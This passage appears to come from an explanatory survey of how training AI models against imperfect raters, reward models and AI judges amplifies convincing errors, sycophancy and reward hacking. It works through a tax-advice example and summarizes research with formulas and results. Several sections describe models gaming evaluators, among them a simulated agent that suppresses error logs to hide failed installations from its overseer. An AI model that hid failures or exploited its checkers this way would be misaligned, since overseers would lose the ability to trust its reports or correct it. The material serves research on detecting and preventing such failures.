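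where the covariance is over the starting model's answers. For the convincing tax errors at β = 2, the covariance is 0.285 and Z is 5.85. The frequency therefore rises by 4.9 percentage points, from 2 percent to the 7 percent in the table.

Under weak pressure, the sign of this covariance depends only on whether answers with the feature have a higher average rating than those without it. Under strong pressure, it depends mostly on the few answers with the highest ratings. In the tax example, right answers average 1 and wrong ones only 0.1, so weak pressure favors right answers even though strong pressure ruins the model. The reversal can also go the other way, as in an example by Shapira and colleagues where every sycophantic answer gets a middling rating, while most corrections get a low one and a few get a very high one. Weak pressure then makes the model more sycophantic, and strong pressure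 makes it less so. A short trial run may therefore be misleading about the effect of stronger pressure.

The theorem has a counterpart for best-of-N sampling, in which the developers leave the model alone, draw N answers and keep the one with the highest rating. Let U(a) be the fraction of the model's answers that rate no higher than a. A given draw of a wins if none of the other N − 1 draws rates higher, which has probability U(a)^(N−1), and a has N chances to come up. Ignoring ties, the change in frequency is

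N · Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Only the order of the ratings matters here, so a rating of 1.01 for the convincing errors would do exactly as much harm as 1.5. In the tax example, the chosen answer is right unless some draft is a convincing error or all of them are visibly wrong, which gives an accuracy of 0.98^N − 0.28^N. Accuracy peaks at 92 percent with three drafts, drops below the original 70 percent at 18, and is 13 percent at 100. Rarity offers more protection than in the exponential formula. An error that occurs once in a million answers needs about 700,000 drafts to have an even chance of appearing among them.

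The ratings usually come from a reward model trained on comparisons. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that a rater prefers answer a to answer b equal r(a) − r(b), where r is the reward. Shapira and colleagues define a rater bias B as the average log-odds with which raters prefer an answer that endorses the user's false belief to one that corrects it. If the raters' choices fit this model and there are unlimited data, the average reward for endorsing answers minus the average reward for correcting answers is exactly B.

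Raters with a slight preference for agreement can produce a model that nearly always agrees. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time. The reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If all answers within each group, agreeing and not agreeing, have the same reward, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. A model that initially agreed 10 percent of the time then agrees about 46 percent of the time at β = 5 and about 87 percent at β = 10.

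The direction of the bias can differ from the majority of votes, because lopsided comparisons weigh more. Suppose that raters choose each of nine agreeing answers 60 percent of the time, but a tenth is so absurd that they choose it only 1 percent of the time. Agreement wins 54 percent of all comparisons, yet B is −0.09, so weak optimization makes the model slightly less sycophantic. If the raters' choices do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, B guarantees a reward gap in favor of agreement only when it exceeds a margin that grows with the misfit.

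Raters may prefer agreement because they find it more supportive or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's agreeing answers and m₀ the average over its correcting ones. The penalty is

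λ = max{0, (1/β) · log(m₁/m₀)}.

For the raters with the 60–40 leaning, λ is 0.41, which cancels the reward gap. The penalty keeps agreement at the starting model's level with the smallest possible KL divergence from the result of ordinary training. It can't remove sycophancy that the starting model already had. It also requires detecting, during training, when the user's belief is false and the answer endorses it. Shapira and colleagues point out that any such detector will make mistakes, which training may exploit. Convincing errors in general are even harder to detect, since a developer who could recognize them would not have rated them highly.

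In the experiments, a user either suggests a wrong answer to a factual question, for example that muscle can turn into fat without exercise, or challenges the model's answer with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, the researchers had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and this fraction was similar for reward models with about 0.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Tone may explain some of the gap in scores, because the instructions that produced agreement also made the answers more encouraging.

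The researchers then applied best-of-N sampling to another model. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where the reward models had favored agreement and fell on the other prompts, as the theory predicts. They did not test the minimal correction, and their theorems assume perfect optimization and unlimited comparisons.

### Why random errors mostly cancel

Sycophancy is a systematic error, but errors can also be random. Suppose the adviser either approves or rejects each answer, and at random she approves 10 percent of wrong answers and rejects 20 percent of right ones. Right answers then earn an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1. The errors shrink the gap from 1 to 0.7, but right answers still earn more.

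In general, if errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right, then

average rating = FP + J · (1 if right, 0 if wrong), with J = 1 − FP − FN,

where FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates. Many training methods compare each answer's rating with the average for a group of answers to the same question. As Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, explain, subtracting that average removes the constant FP and leaves a learning signal J times its original size.

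Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this does over a whole training run. Let p be the probability of a wrong answer, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the ratings. In an idealized version of a common algorithm,

dp/dt = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)².

If J is positive, p falls toward zero, and noise in the ratings only affects how long that takes. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. At J = 0 the model learns nothing, and below zero it gets steadily worse. Rad and colleagues reproduced this reversal by flipping rewards at random. Random errors can still lower final accuracy if the developers stop after a fixed number of steps or penalize departures from the starting model. With the penalty, random errors have the same effect as reducing β to J·β.

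Approval optimization handles an overseer's random errors rather well. A model trained on her ratings can in principle learn to give the right answer every time, whereas one that imitates her and samples its answers errs as often as she does.

But this result depends on all the errors being random. If some are systematic, J can be high before training even though the run later goes wrong. Suppose the overseer rejects 10 percent of right answers at random, rejects every visibly wrong answer, and approves every convincing one. For the starting model in the tax example, the false positive rate is 2/30, or 6.7 percent, and J is 0.83. Yet convincing errors receive an average reward of 1, and right answers only 0.9. As training removes the visible errors, the wrong answers that remain are all convincing, so the false positive rate rises to 100 percent and J falls to −0.1. Without the random rejections,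 right answers and convincing errors would have received the same reward, and the damage would have stayed below 3 percent.

### A reward model that is accurate on average

Developers usually check a reward model on comparisons like those it trained on. Suppose that in the tax example the reward model's only mistake is the rating of 1.5. Its average error over the starting model's answers is then 0.02 × 1.5, or 0.03. Despite this small average error, strong optimization against the reward model produces a model that is nearly always wrong.

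Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call this an error-regret mismatch. Regret measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible one, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Let D be the distribution of situations and actions on which developers train the reward model, and let ε be the largest average error they accept on D, as a fraction of the true reward's range. Fluri, Lang and colleagues call D safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads to an optimized policy with regret below a limit L.

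If D gives every possible action some probability, a small enough ε makes it safe. Let d be the probability of the rarest action. The guarantee requires ε to be below L·d/√2, and often lower. If the rarest action makes up a billionth of the data and L is 0.1, the average error must be below about 7 in 100 billion. This threshold is tight up to a factor of √2, so the theorem can't be improved much.

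For any fixed ε, however, D is unsafe if there is a bad policy whose actions together make up less than a fraction ε of D. A reward model can rate those actions far too highly and still have a low average error if it is right about everything else. Sometimes no choice of data helps. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no actions in common, at least one of them must have a share of ε or less in D, because the shares cannot add up to more than 1. With an accepted error of 1 percent, a hundred such policies are enough. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that could answer a dangerous question in countless styles, including one that replaces every space with a cat emoji, which are too many for the reward model's training data to cover.

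Penalizing departures from the starting model doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with a KL penalty is still unsafe if, for every prompt, there is some bad answer that the starting model is unlikely enough to give. (With a small enough average error, a penalty can guarantee an improvement on the starting model, as long as the starting model is not already the best policy under the penalized objective.)

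These are worst-case results. A single disastrous reward model is enough to make D unsafe, even if no real training procedure would produce it. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case. The theorems show only that a low test error does not guarantee safety.

### What a penalty for leaving the starting model can limit

In the tax example, a model that gives only right answers has a KL divergence from the starting model of log(1/0.7), or 0.36, while a model that gives only convincing errors has a divergence of log(1/0.02), or 3.9. A limit of 0.36 would therefore allow the first model and exclude the second. But training raises the rating as far as the limit permits, and the highest-rated model within that limit is right about 87 percent of the time and convincingly wrong about 12 percent.

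The limit on KL divergence caps how common an error can become, but not how bad a single answer can be. If the divergence stays below 1, an error that starts in 2 percent of answers cannot exceed about 43 percent, however highly it is rated.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found a case where even a very strict limit on KL divergence fails. Raising an answer's probability from q to a much larger but still small α produces a KL divergence of roughly α · log(α/q). Going from one in a million to one in a hundred produces only about 0.09. If the reward model mistakenly rates that answer 1,000, the average rating rises by 10 while 99 percent of the model's behavior stays the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the ratings are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, some policies have an arbitrarily high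 average rating and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, yet their actual quality can be no better than the starting model's.

Light-tailed errors are much less harmful if they are also independent of quality. If true quality and the reward model's error are both normally distributed with the same variance, choosing answers rated one point higher raises true quality by half a point on average. Average quality therefore rises more slowly than the rating, but it never falls. Under similar assumptions, Kwa and colleagues show that loosening the penalty lets true quality grow without limit.

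They also examined two open reward models, whose scores looked mostly light-tailed. They searched for token sequences with extreme scores, and the best one was so improbable that using it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only 0.026. The assumption of independence is harder to defend, and they doubt that it holds in practice. A rating scale with a maximum rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it would not have prevented the failure of the tax model, whose ratings never went above 1.5.

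*Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows that replacing KL with the chi-squared divergence can give a stronger guarantee. For the same change in probability, the penalty becomes roughly α²/q, so going from one in a million to one in a hundred gives a penalty of 100 instead of 0.09. The penalty applies to how often the system takes each action in each situation over a whole task. With it, optimizing the rating provably improves the true reward, and in tests on several simulated tasks it often did better than KL. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates the required strength as proportional to √(1 − c²), where c is the correlation between rating and true reward under the starting policy. To set the strength, developers must estimate c, which requires at least some trusted measurements of quality. A high correlation is no protection by itself, as in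 the tax example, where it is 0.90.

### Overoptimization curves

Much of this theory came after an experiment at OpenAI. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure how true quality changes as optimization continues, but human ratings were too expensive. They let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the humans, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimized language models against the smaller ones. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the curves fitted

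gold score = d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N, and
gold score = d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

with separate constants a and b for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Under this formula the score peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at about the same KL divergence. In these runs, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. Harmless, normally distributed errors would have slowed the gold score's rise without reversing it, so its fall shows that some of the reward models' errors were of another kind.

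*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the true quality of best-of-N responses either moves in one direction as N grows or turns exactly once. It may rise and then fall, as in the tax example, or fall and then recover. The paper's method for finding the best N needs examples whose true quality is known. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead subtracts a penalty from the score of any response that looks unfamiliar. On school mathematics problems, the accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as N increased, but with the penalty it kept improving.

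The 2022 experiment left open how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an answer for a simplified model in which the true quality of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation s:

gain in true quality ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)}).

K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and q is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of M. A smaller K wastes information, and a larger one risks overoptimization. More comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, since going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

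Aouad and colleagues tested the formula over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, and it fitted the peak scores closely. The formula still fitted well when they added random noise that reversed about a third of the preferences, which agrees with the result that random errors slow learning without changing its direction.

In both experiments the gold model defined what counted as quality, so the overseer could not be systematically wrong. The curves show what happens when a reward model imperfectly learns the judgments of an overseer who makes no mistakes. More comparisons help the reward model learn those judgments more accurately, but if the adviser herself prefers the convincing error, they will only make it reproduce that preference more exactly.

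## Why an evaluator misses the errors selected against it

Suppose the adviser who rated the drafts also reviews the finished model, reading 1,000 of its answers and marking every mistake she notices. She will find few, because she gave low ratings to the mistakes she could recognize, and training made them rare. Similarly, once a writer has fixed everything a spell checker flags, the typos that remain are real words, such as "form" for "from", and running the checker again finds nothing.

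An evaluator gives low ratings to the wrong answers she recognizes and high ratings to the ones she doesn't. Training makes the low-rated errors rarer and leaves the high-rated ones as common as before or makes them more common, so she can recognize a shrinking share of the errors that remain. This can happen even if the model doesn't intend to deceive her. Choosing the draft she rates highest from several has the same effect, even though it doesn't change the model.

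In the tax example, 28 percent of the starting model's answers were visibly wrong and 2 percent were convincing errors, which the adviser rated 1.5 points higher. At optimization pressure β, the share of errors that the adviser can catch is

28 / (28 + 2·e^(1.5β)).

| β | Errors caught per 1,000 answers | Errors missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 280 | 20 | 93% |
| 2 | 48 | 69 | 41% |
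| 4 | 6 | 173 | 3% |

As β increases from 2 to 4, the number of errors the evaluator finds drops from 48 to 6, while the actual number of errors rises by more than half.

A low catch rate doesn't prove that the model has gotten worse. If the convincing errors had rated only as high as right answers, she would catch 20 percent of the errors at β = 4, but there would be only 35 errors in 1,000 answers, down from 300. As β rose further, her catch rate would approach zero while the errors leveled off at 28 per 1,000. In the original example, where convincing errors rate higher than right answers, about 800 answers in 1,000 are wrong at β = 10. She would catch almost none of the errors in either case, so she can't tell from her review which model she has.

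### Blind spots under imitation

Imitation can also leave the overseer unable to catch the AI's errors. The demonstrator in the earlier example made scattered slips in 20 percent of her answers and applied last year's threshold in another 10 percent. If an imitator samples its answers, she would catch the slips, which are two thirds of its errors. If it always gives the most likely answer, its only errors come from using the old threshold, and she would catch none of them.

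Proofreading the demonstrations has a similar result. If she deletes every answer in which she spots a mistake, 70 right answers remain for every 10 that use the old threshold. A model that imitates the remaining answers and samples its own is wrong 12.5 percent of the time, and all of its wrong answers look right to her.

The two schemes differ more in how common the hidden errors can become. If an imitator always gives the most likely answer, an error that appears in 2 percent of the demonstrator's answers to a question disappears, whether or not she would have recognized it. Under approval optimization, an equally rare error can become the AI's usual answer because she prefers it.

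An inspector can find all of a perfect imitator's errors in its demonstrations, so checking those against the current handbook will reveal the old threshold. An approval-trained model, however, may cite a section of the tax code that the adviser has never mentioned. The starting model must have been able to produce that citation, but perhaps so rarely that nobody had seen it. Real imitators also make errors that aren't in their demonstrations, especially in unfamiliar situations. Those errors can look convincing too, but training didn't favor them for looking convincing.

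### An evaluator who sees only part of the work

So far the adviser has missed errors because she had her facts wrong or trusted citations. An evaluator can also miss an error because it happened out of sight. An AI agent that installs software may run hundreds of commands, but the person rating it sees only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyzes what approval optimization does in this situation.

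Let s be everything that happened and G(s) its true value to the evaluator. She sees only an observation, such as the log, and forms a belief about which events could have produced it. Her rating, G_obs(s), is the average value of those possibilities, weighted by how likely she considers each one. She can then make two kinds of error:

overestimation: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

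At least one of these is always zero, so G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻. Averaging over everything an agent does gives

average rating − average true value = average E⁺ − average E⁻.

Compare the agent with the highest true value to the agent with the highest rating, and suppose neither is best by the other's measure. The second agent has a higher rating and a lower true value than the first, so the left side of the equation is larger for the second agent. The right side must be larger too, so the evaluator overestimates the second agent more, underestimates it less, or both.

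Lang and colleagues call the result deceptive inflation if the agent's rating and the evaluator's overestimation are both higher than for the truly best agent, whether or not the agent intends to deceive. They call it overjustification if the evaluator's underestimation and the agent's true value are both lower than for the best agent, because the agent then gives up real value to make its work look better. They prove that at least one of the two must occur, assuming unlimited comparisons and that the same events always produce the same observation.

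In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation does not appear in the log. The evaluator dislikes this, and a hidden failure subtracts a further r points.

Suppose the log mentions only the drivers. Either the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or it hid a failure, for a total of −4 − r. If the evaluator gives the hidden failure a probability p, she rates this log 1 − p(5 + r). She rates a visible failure −4. Hiding a failure therefore earns a higher rating than showing it whenever

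p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 5, hiding a failure gets the agent a higher rating unless the evaluator thinks it more likely than not that the agent hid something. If her suspicion is 20 percent, she rates the short log −1 when its true value is −9. Compared with a visible failure, each hidden one then raises the agent's rating by 3 points and leaves the evaluator 5 points worse off.

More suspicion stops the hiding but can cause the other failure. Suppose she now puts the chance of a hidden failure at 60 percent, and the CUDA installation has only a 20 percent chance of success. The agent should stop after the drivers, for a true value of 1, but she would rate the resulting log −5 because it looks like a cover-up. Trying the installation with full logging is worth −1 on average, and she can see everything, so she also rates it −1. The highest-rated agent therefore attempts an installation that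 will probably fail, and scores 2 points lower in true value, on average, than if it had stopped. When Lang and colleagues trained simple simulated agents on the CUDA task, the agents switched from hiding errors to showing them at exactly the point the formula predicted.

A possible remedy is to give the training algorithm a model of what the evaluator saw and believed. In four small tests, this method found the truly best action three times, while standard training never did. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the evaluator's feedback did not contain enough information to determine the best action. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so the algorithm can't learn from the evaluator's comparisons how she would value each case separately. The method also requires knowing her beliefs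 exactly, and a real evaluator may not have a belief about every command an agent ran.

The gap would disappear if she reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the trained agent behaves, because she could give the right average rating without seeing any logs. A 20 percent suspicion might be accurate for the starting model, but it becomes wrong because training changes how often the agent hides failures while her beliefs stay the same.

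### Fixed checkers and better models

Experiments with AI checkers give some idea of how quickly a fixed evaluator can start missing errors as the models it checks get stronger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then checked solutions from all 15 without an answer key. On mathematics problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, one checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Some of this drop may come from the resemblance between the two Qwen models, but nearly all the checkers showed the same trend.

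Weak models often contradicted themselves or got basic arithmetic wrong. Strong models tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A better checker helped little against such errors. With strong models, replacing a 7-billion-parameter checker with GPT-4o, a leading commercial model at the time, barely improved results.

These experiments compare different models, and nobody had trained the stronger ones against these checkers. They show that better models make errors that are harder to detect, which is related to the selection argument but doesn't test it directly. Fewer errors can also go undetected even when the checker catches a smaller share of them. If a model is wrong half the time and its checker rejects 68 percent of the wrong answers, 16 in every 100 answers are undetected errors. If a model is wrong 10 percent of the time and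 its checker rejects 17 percent of the wrong answers, about 8 in every 100 are.

A more direct test has to follow a single model through training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and science questions. The evaluator, another AI, had a list of criteria for each question and marked which ones the answer met. Every 25 training steps, the researchers asked three stronger models whether the answers really met the criteria that the evaluator had newly marked as met. They counted a mark as wrong only if all three rejected it.

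With a weak checker, the share of new marks that were wrong rose during training from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. The selection argument predicts this rise, because fewer genuine improvements remain as training goes on. With a strong checker, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. Before training, the weak checker wrongly accepted criteria about two to four times as often as the strong one, but over the training runs it produced about seven times as many wrong marks, so a test on the starting model's answers would probably have understated the difference between the checkers.

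The wrong marks fell into a few types. For instance, the checker accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that discussed the right topic without making the required claim. The mix of types hardly changed during training and differed little between the two checkers. In these runs, training exploited weaknesses the checker had from the start and did not uncover new ones.

Even the strong checker missed things that mattered, because the list of criteria it used left them out. It applied the list fairly well, but the criteria mostly covered whether an answer included particular content. Training made answers more complete, but also less accurate and less concise. According to Gupta and Joshi, judges who compared answers without the list preferred the original model to the trained one on 78.4 percent of prompts.

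Developers may be able to tell that training has stopped helping without a panel of stronger judges. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the criteria in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers became when they removed the criteria. This gap narrows as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak checkers, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, while the checkers' own scores kept rising almost to the end.

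Errors that the checker misses do not always multiply. Gupta and Joshi note that in the experiment with leaky program tests, wrong programs that passed did not become more common over 800 training steps. They also caution that for checkers with an answer key or a set of tests, a decline during training is still mostly a hypothesis.

### When a second evaluator helps

The adviser could ask a colleague to check the model's answers too. How much this helps depends on whether the two of them miss the same errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express this in a formula. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two evaluators accept, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

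p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one evaluator accepts 10 percent of false claims and a second accepts 5 percent, 0.5 percent of false claims get past both when the evaluators' errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5 percent do. The share can reach 5 percent if the first evaluator accepts every false claim that the second accepts.

Selection makes the correlation between the two evaluators' errors matter more. After strong optimization against the first evaluator, nearly all the remaining errors are ones it accepts. If the two evaluators' errors are independent, the second still accepts 5 percent of them. If the correlation is 0.3, it accepts about 25 percent, and in the worst case it accepts half. A second evaluator that seemed to catch 95 percent of errors before training may therefore catch a much smaller share of those that remain afterward.

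Gorbett and colleagues measured correlations in about this range among 15 open models that judged the same claims. They used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activations and found an average correlation of 0.36 between models from the same family and 0.26 between models from different families. Pairing models from different families only slightly reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another kind of classifier, this share was slightly higher across families than within them.

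They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. The method is to ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72 and, separately, whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error, because the two answers can't both be right. But if both answer yes only to the second question, their answers are consistent and the check finds nothing. An evaluator trained to be consistent would therefore nearly always pass, whatever errors it shares.

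Adding more judges runs into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine leading models from seven families decide, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, a standard formula gives the number of independent votes that they are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy. The best single judge matched or beat the panel on every dataset. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

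Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same questions. This comparison favors people, however, because an answer counted as correct if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, even if it was a common misconception.

More accurate judges may not make more independent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers. Errors selected against one judge can also fool another. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained against judges that reason before scoring learned patterns that fooled much stronger judges, including GPT-4.1. *CARE*, a method for combining judges' scores, is designed to separate quality from biases the judges share, such as favoring long answers. Gupta and Joshi report that it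 beat majority voting on most benchmarks, but nobody has tested it during reinforcement learning.

It also matters whether the second evaluator takes part in training. Suppose the adviser's colleague recognizes three quarters of the convincing tax errors. If she only reviews the finished model at β = 10, she finds about 600 errors in 1,000 answers, so the developers know that something has gone badly wrong. If they instead train on the lower of the two advisers' ratings, the convincing errors that both advisers miss start at 0.5 percent of answers instead of 2 percent, and become as common as right answers at a β of about 10 instead of about 7. This delays the problem, but she can't warn the developers about the remaining errors because she misses them too.

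A second evaluator is most useful if it has information that the first one lacks. For the helpline, it could be a simple program that looks up every section of the tax code that an answer cites. The program would catch every invented section, however persuasive the answer. It would still accept a real section that doesn't apply to the caller. If the developers added the program to the training, the errors that remained would be convincing ones of that kind.

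## Experiments with flawed and uneven demonstrations

In theory, an imitator that always gives its most likely answer avoids the errors that vary among its demonstrators but repeats the ones they share. Researchers can test this by choosing the demonstrations themselves. They have trained chess models only on games played by weak players, mixed wrong answers into training data at known rates, and had robots copy people with little experience operating robots.

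### Chess models trained on weak players

Zhang and colleagues used chess to test their propositions about models outperforming their demonstrators. Starting from about a billion human games on the website Lichess, they trained small language models to predict the next move. One model trained only on players rated 1000 or below, and two others had caps of 1300 and 1500. The models received each game as a line of text, without a board or the rules, and forfeited if they failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. The researchers rated each model by having it play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

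When the models sampled their moves, none of them surpassed its cap. When they almost always played the most likely move, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This made the model capped at 1000 more than 400 points stronger than any player it had imitated. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

The improvement came from a small number of positions. Playing the most likely move raised the 1000-capped model's average chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, from 37.8 to 40.0 percent, but in some positions the gain was more than five percentage points. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they don't all blunder in the same way, so the most likely move tends to avoid the blunders.

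Zhang and colleagues think the 1500-capped model failed because its data were less diverse. In their view, a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. They measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times, and found that variety fell as the cap rose.

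This is fairly weak evidence. Positions that common come mostly from the beginning and end of games, and players can vary their moves because several are good, not because they make different errors. A simpler possibility is that a small model that reads chess as text can't learn to play much above 1500, which would explain why none of the three models did.

### Simulated experts who know a fifth of the facts

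Abreu and colleagues simulated experts so that they could control the errors, which isn't possible with chess players. They took a network of facts with a realistic structure and gave everything in it a fictional name, so that no model could know the facts in advance. Each expert got each fact right with a fixed probability. When an expert got a fact wrong, the program picked a false version for that expert to believe, such as the wrong country, separately from the other experts. The researchers then turned the experts' beliefs into millions of short paragraphs and trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on them.

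With 100 experts who each knew only 20 percent of the facts, the model answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it gave its most likely answer. When it sampled its answers instead, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. About 20 of the 100 experts are right about any given fact, and the other 80 spread their mistakes over many names, so no wrong name gets nearly as many votes. If there were only four wrong names, each would also get about 20 votes, and the right name would have no lead.

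Since people often share misconceptions, Abreu and colleagues also studied experts with specialties. They divided the facts into 5,000 groups and gave each expert an accuracy s for each group. An expert writes down a fact from a group with probability

αs + (1 − α),

where α measures how strongly the experts stick to what they know. With enough experts and a high α, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. This agrees with the condition from the theory that people should mostly answer the questions they are good at.

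The procedure still corrupts each expert's facts separately, so it does not create a misconception that many experts share. A calculation suggests that specialists can correct a shared misconception only if other people rarely mention the subject. Suppose 5 specialists are right about a fact with probability 0.9, 95 other people are right with probability 0.01, and everyone who is wrong believes the same myth. At α = 1, the others rarely mention the subject, and the right fact appears about three times as often as the myth. At α = 0.8, they mention it about 21 percent of the time, and the myth appears more than four times as often as the right fact. An imitator that gives the most likely answer would then repeat the myth every time.

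Abreu and colleagues also asked whether a model can answer questions that none of its demonstrators could. They gave each expert one group of facts, with no errors, and asked a larger model questions that required facts from two experts. The model got 34 percent right, compared with 20 percent for a guess based on simple word statistics. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60 percent right.

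### Language models trained on wrong answers

A model that is already competent in a subject may be less affected by bad demonstrations. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, then a leading commercial model, on 6,000 examples of coding, financial, medical or legal answers. Between 10 and 90 percent of the examples were wrong, either obviously or subtly. Another AI graded the model's answers to new questions. The table shows the share rated dangerous or harmful. Each figure is based on about 50 to 100 answers.

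| Wrong examples | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 65% | 87% | 76% |
| 75% | 52% | 6% | 37% | 9% |
| 50% | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, dangerous answers were rare until about half of the examples were wrong. Poor or dangerous code was no more common when 10 percent of the examples were wrong (3 percent of answers) than in the original GPT-4o (4 percent). These figures do not support their conclusion that even 10 percent of wrong examples causes a dramatic loss of performance and safety.

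The share of answers that the grader rated excellent did fall, from 89 to 16 percent in finance when 10 percent of the training examples were obviously wrong. But the researchers compared these models only with the original GPT-4o. They did not fine-tune a model on correct examples alone, and such a model might also have received fewer excellent ratings. If the correct examples were good but not excellent, a model that imitated them faithfully would write answers of the same quality.

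The models gave their most likely answers in these tests, so the theory predicts some resistance to errors that disagree with each other. GPT-4o's earlier training also favored right answers, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The bad advice also affected behavior outside the task, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained mostly on obviously wrong financial advice told a user to pour water on a pan of burning oil. When 90 percent of the financial examples were wrong, the grader rated 22.5 percent of answers to unrelated questions as evil if the errors were obvious and 38.9 percent if they were subtle. At 75 percent wrong, the shares were 9.5 and 5.0 percent, and at 50 percent or below they were zero. Wrong code had no such effect at any error rate, although earlier experiments by Betley and colleagues had found one from insecure code. So the errors an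 imitator learns from its overseer can spread to other subjects, but in this experiment they did so only when most of her examples were bad.

The type of error matters as well as the number. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports tests on three older language models. In one task, the models learned to classify reviews as positive or negative after the researchers reversed 40 percent of the labels. Because the right label was still the more common one, an ideal imitator that gave the most likely answer would have lost no accuracy. In practice, accuracy fell from 91 to 76 percent for GPT-2, from 94 to 85 percent for Llama-2, and from 94 to 58 percent for Qwen2. Qwen2 did about as well as a model that reproduces the labels at the rates in its data, which would be right 60 percent of the time.

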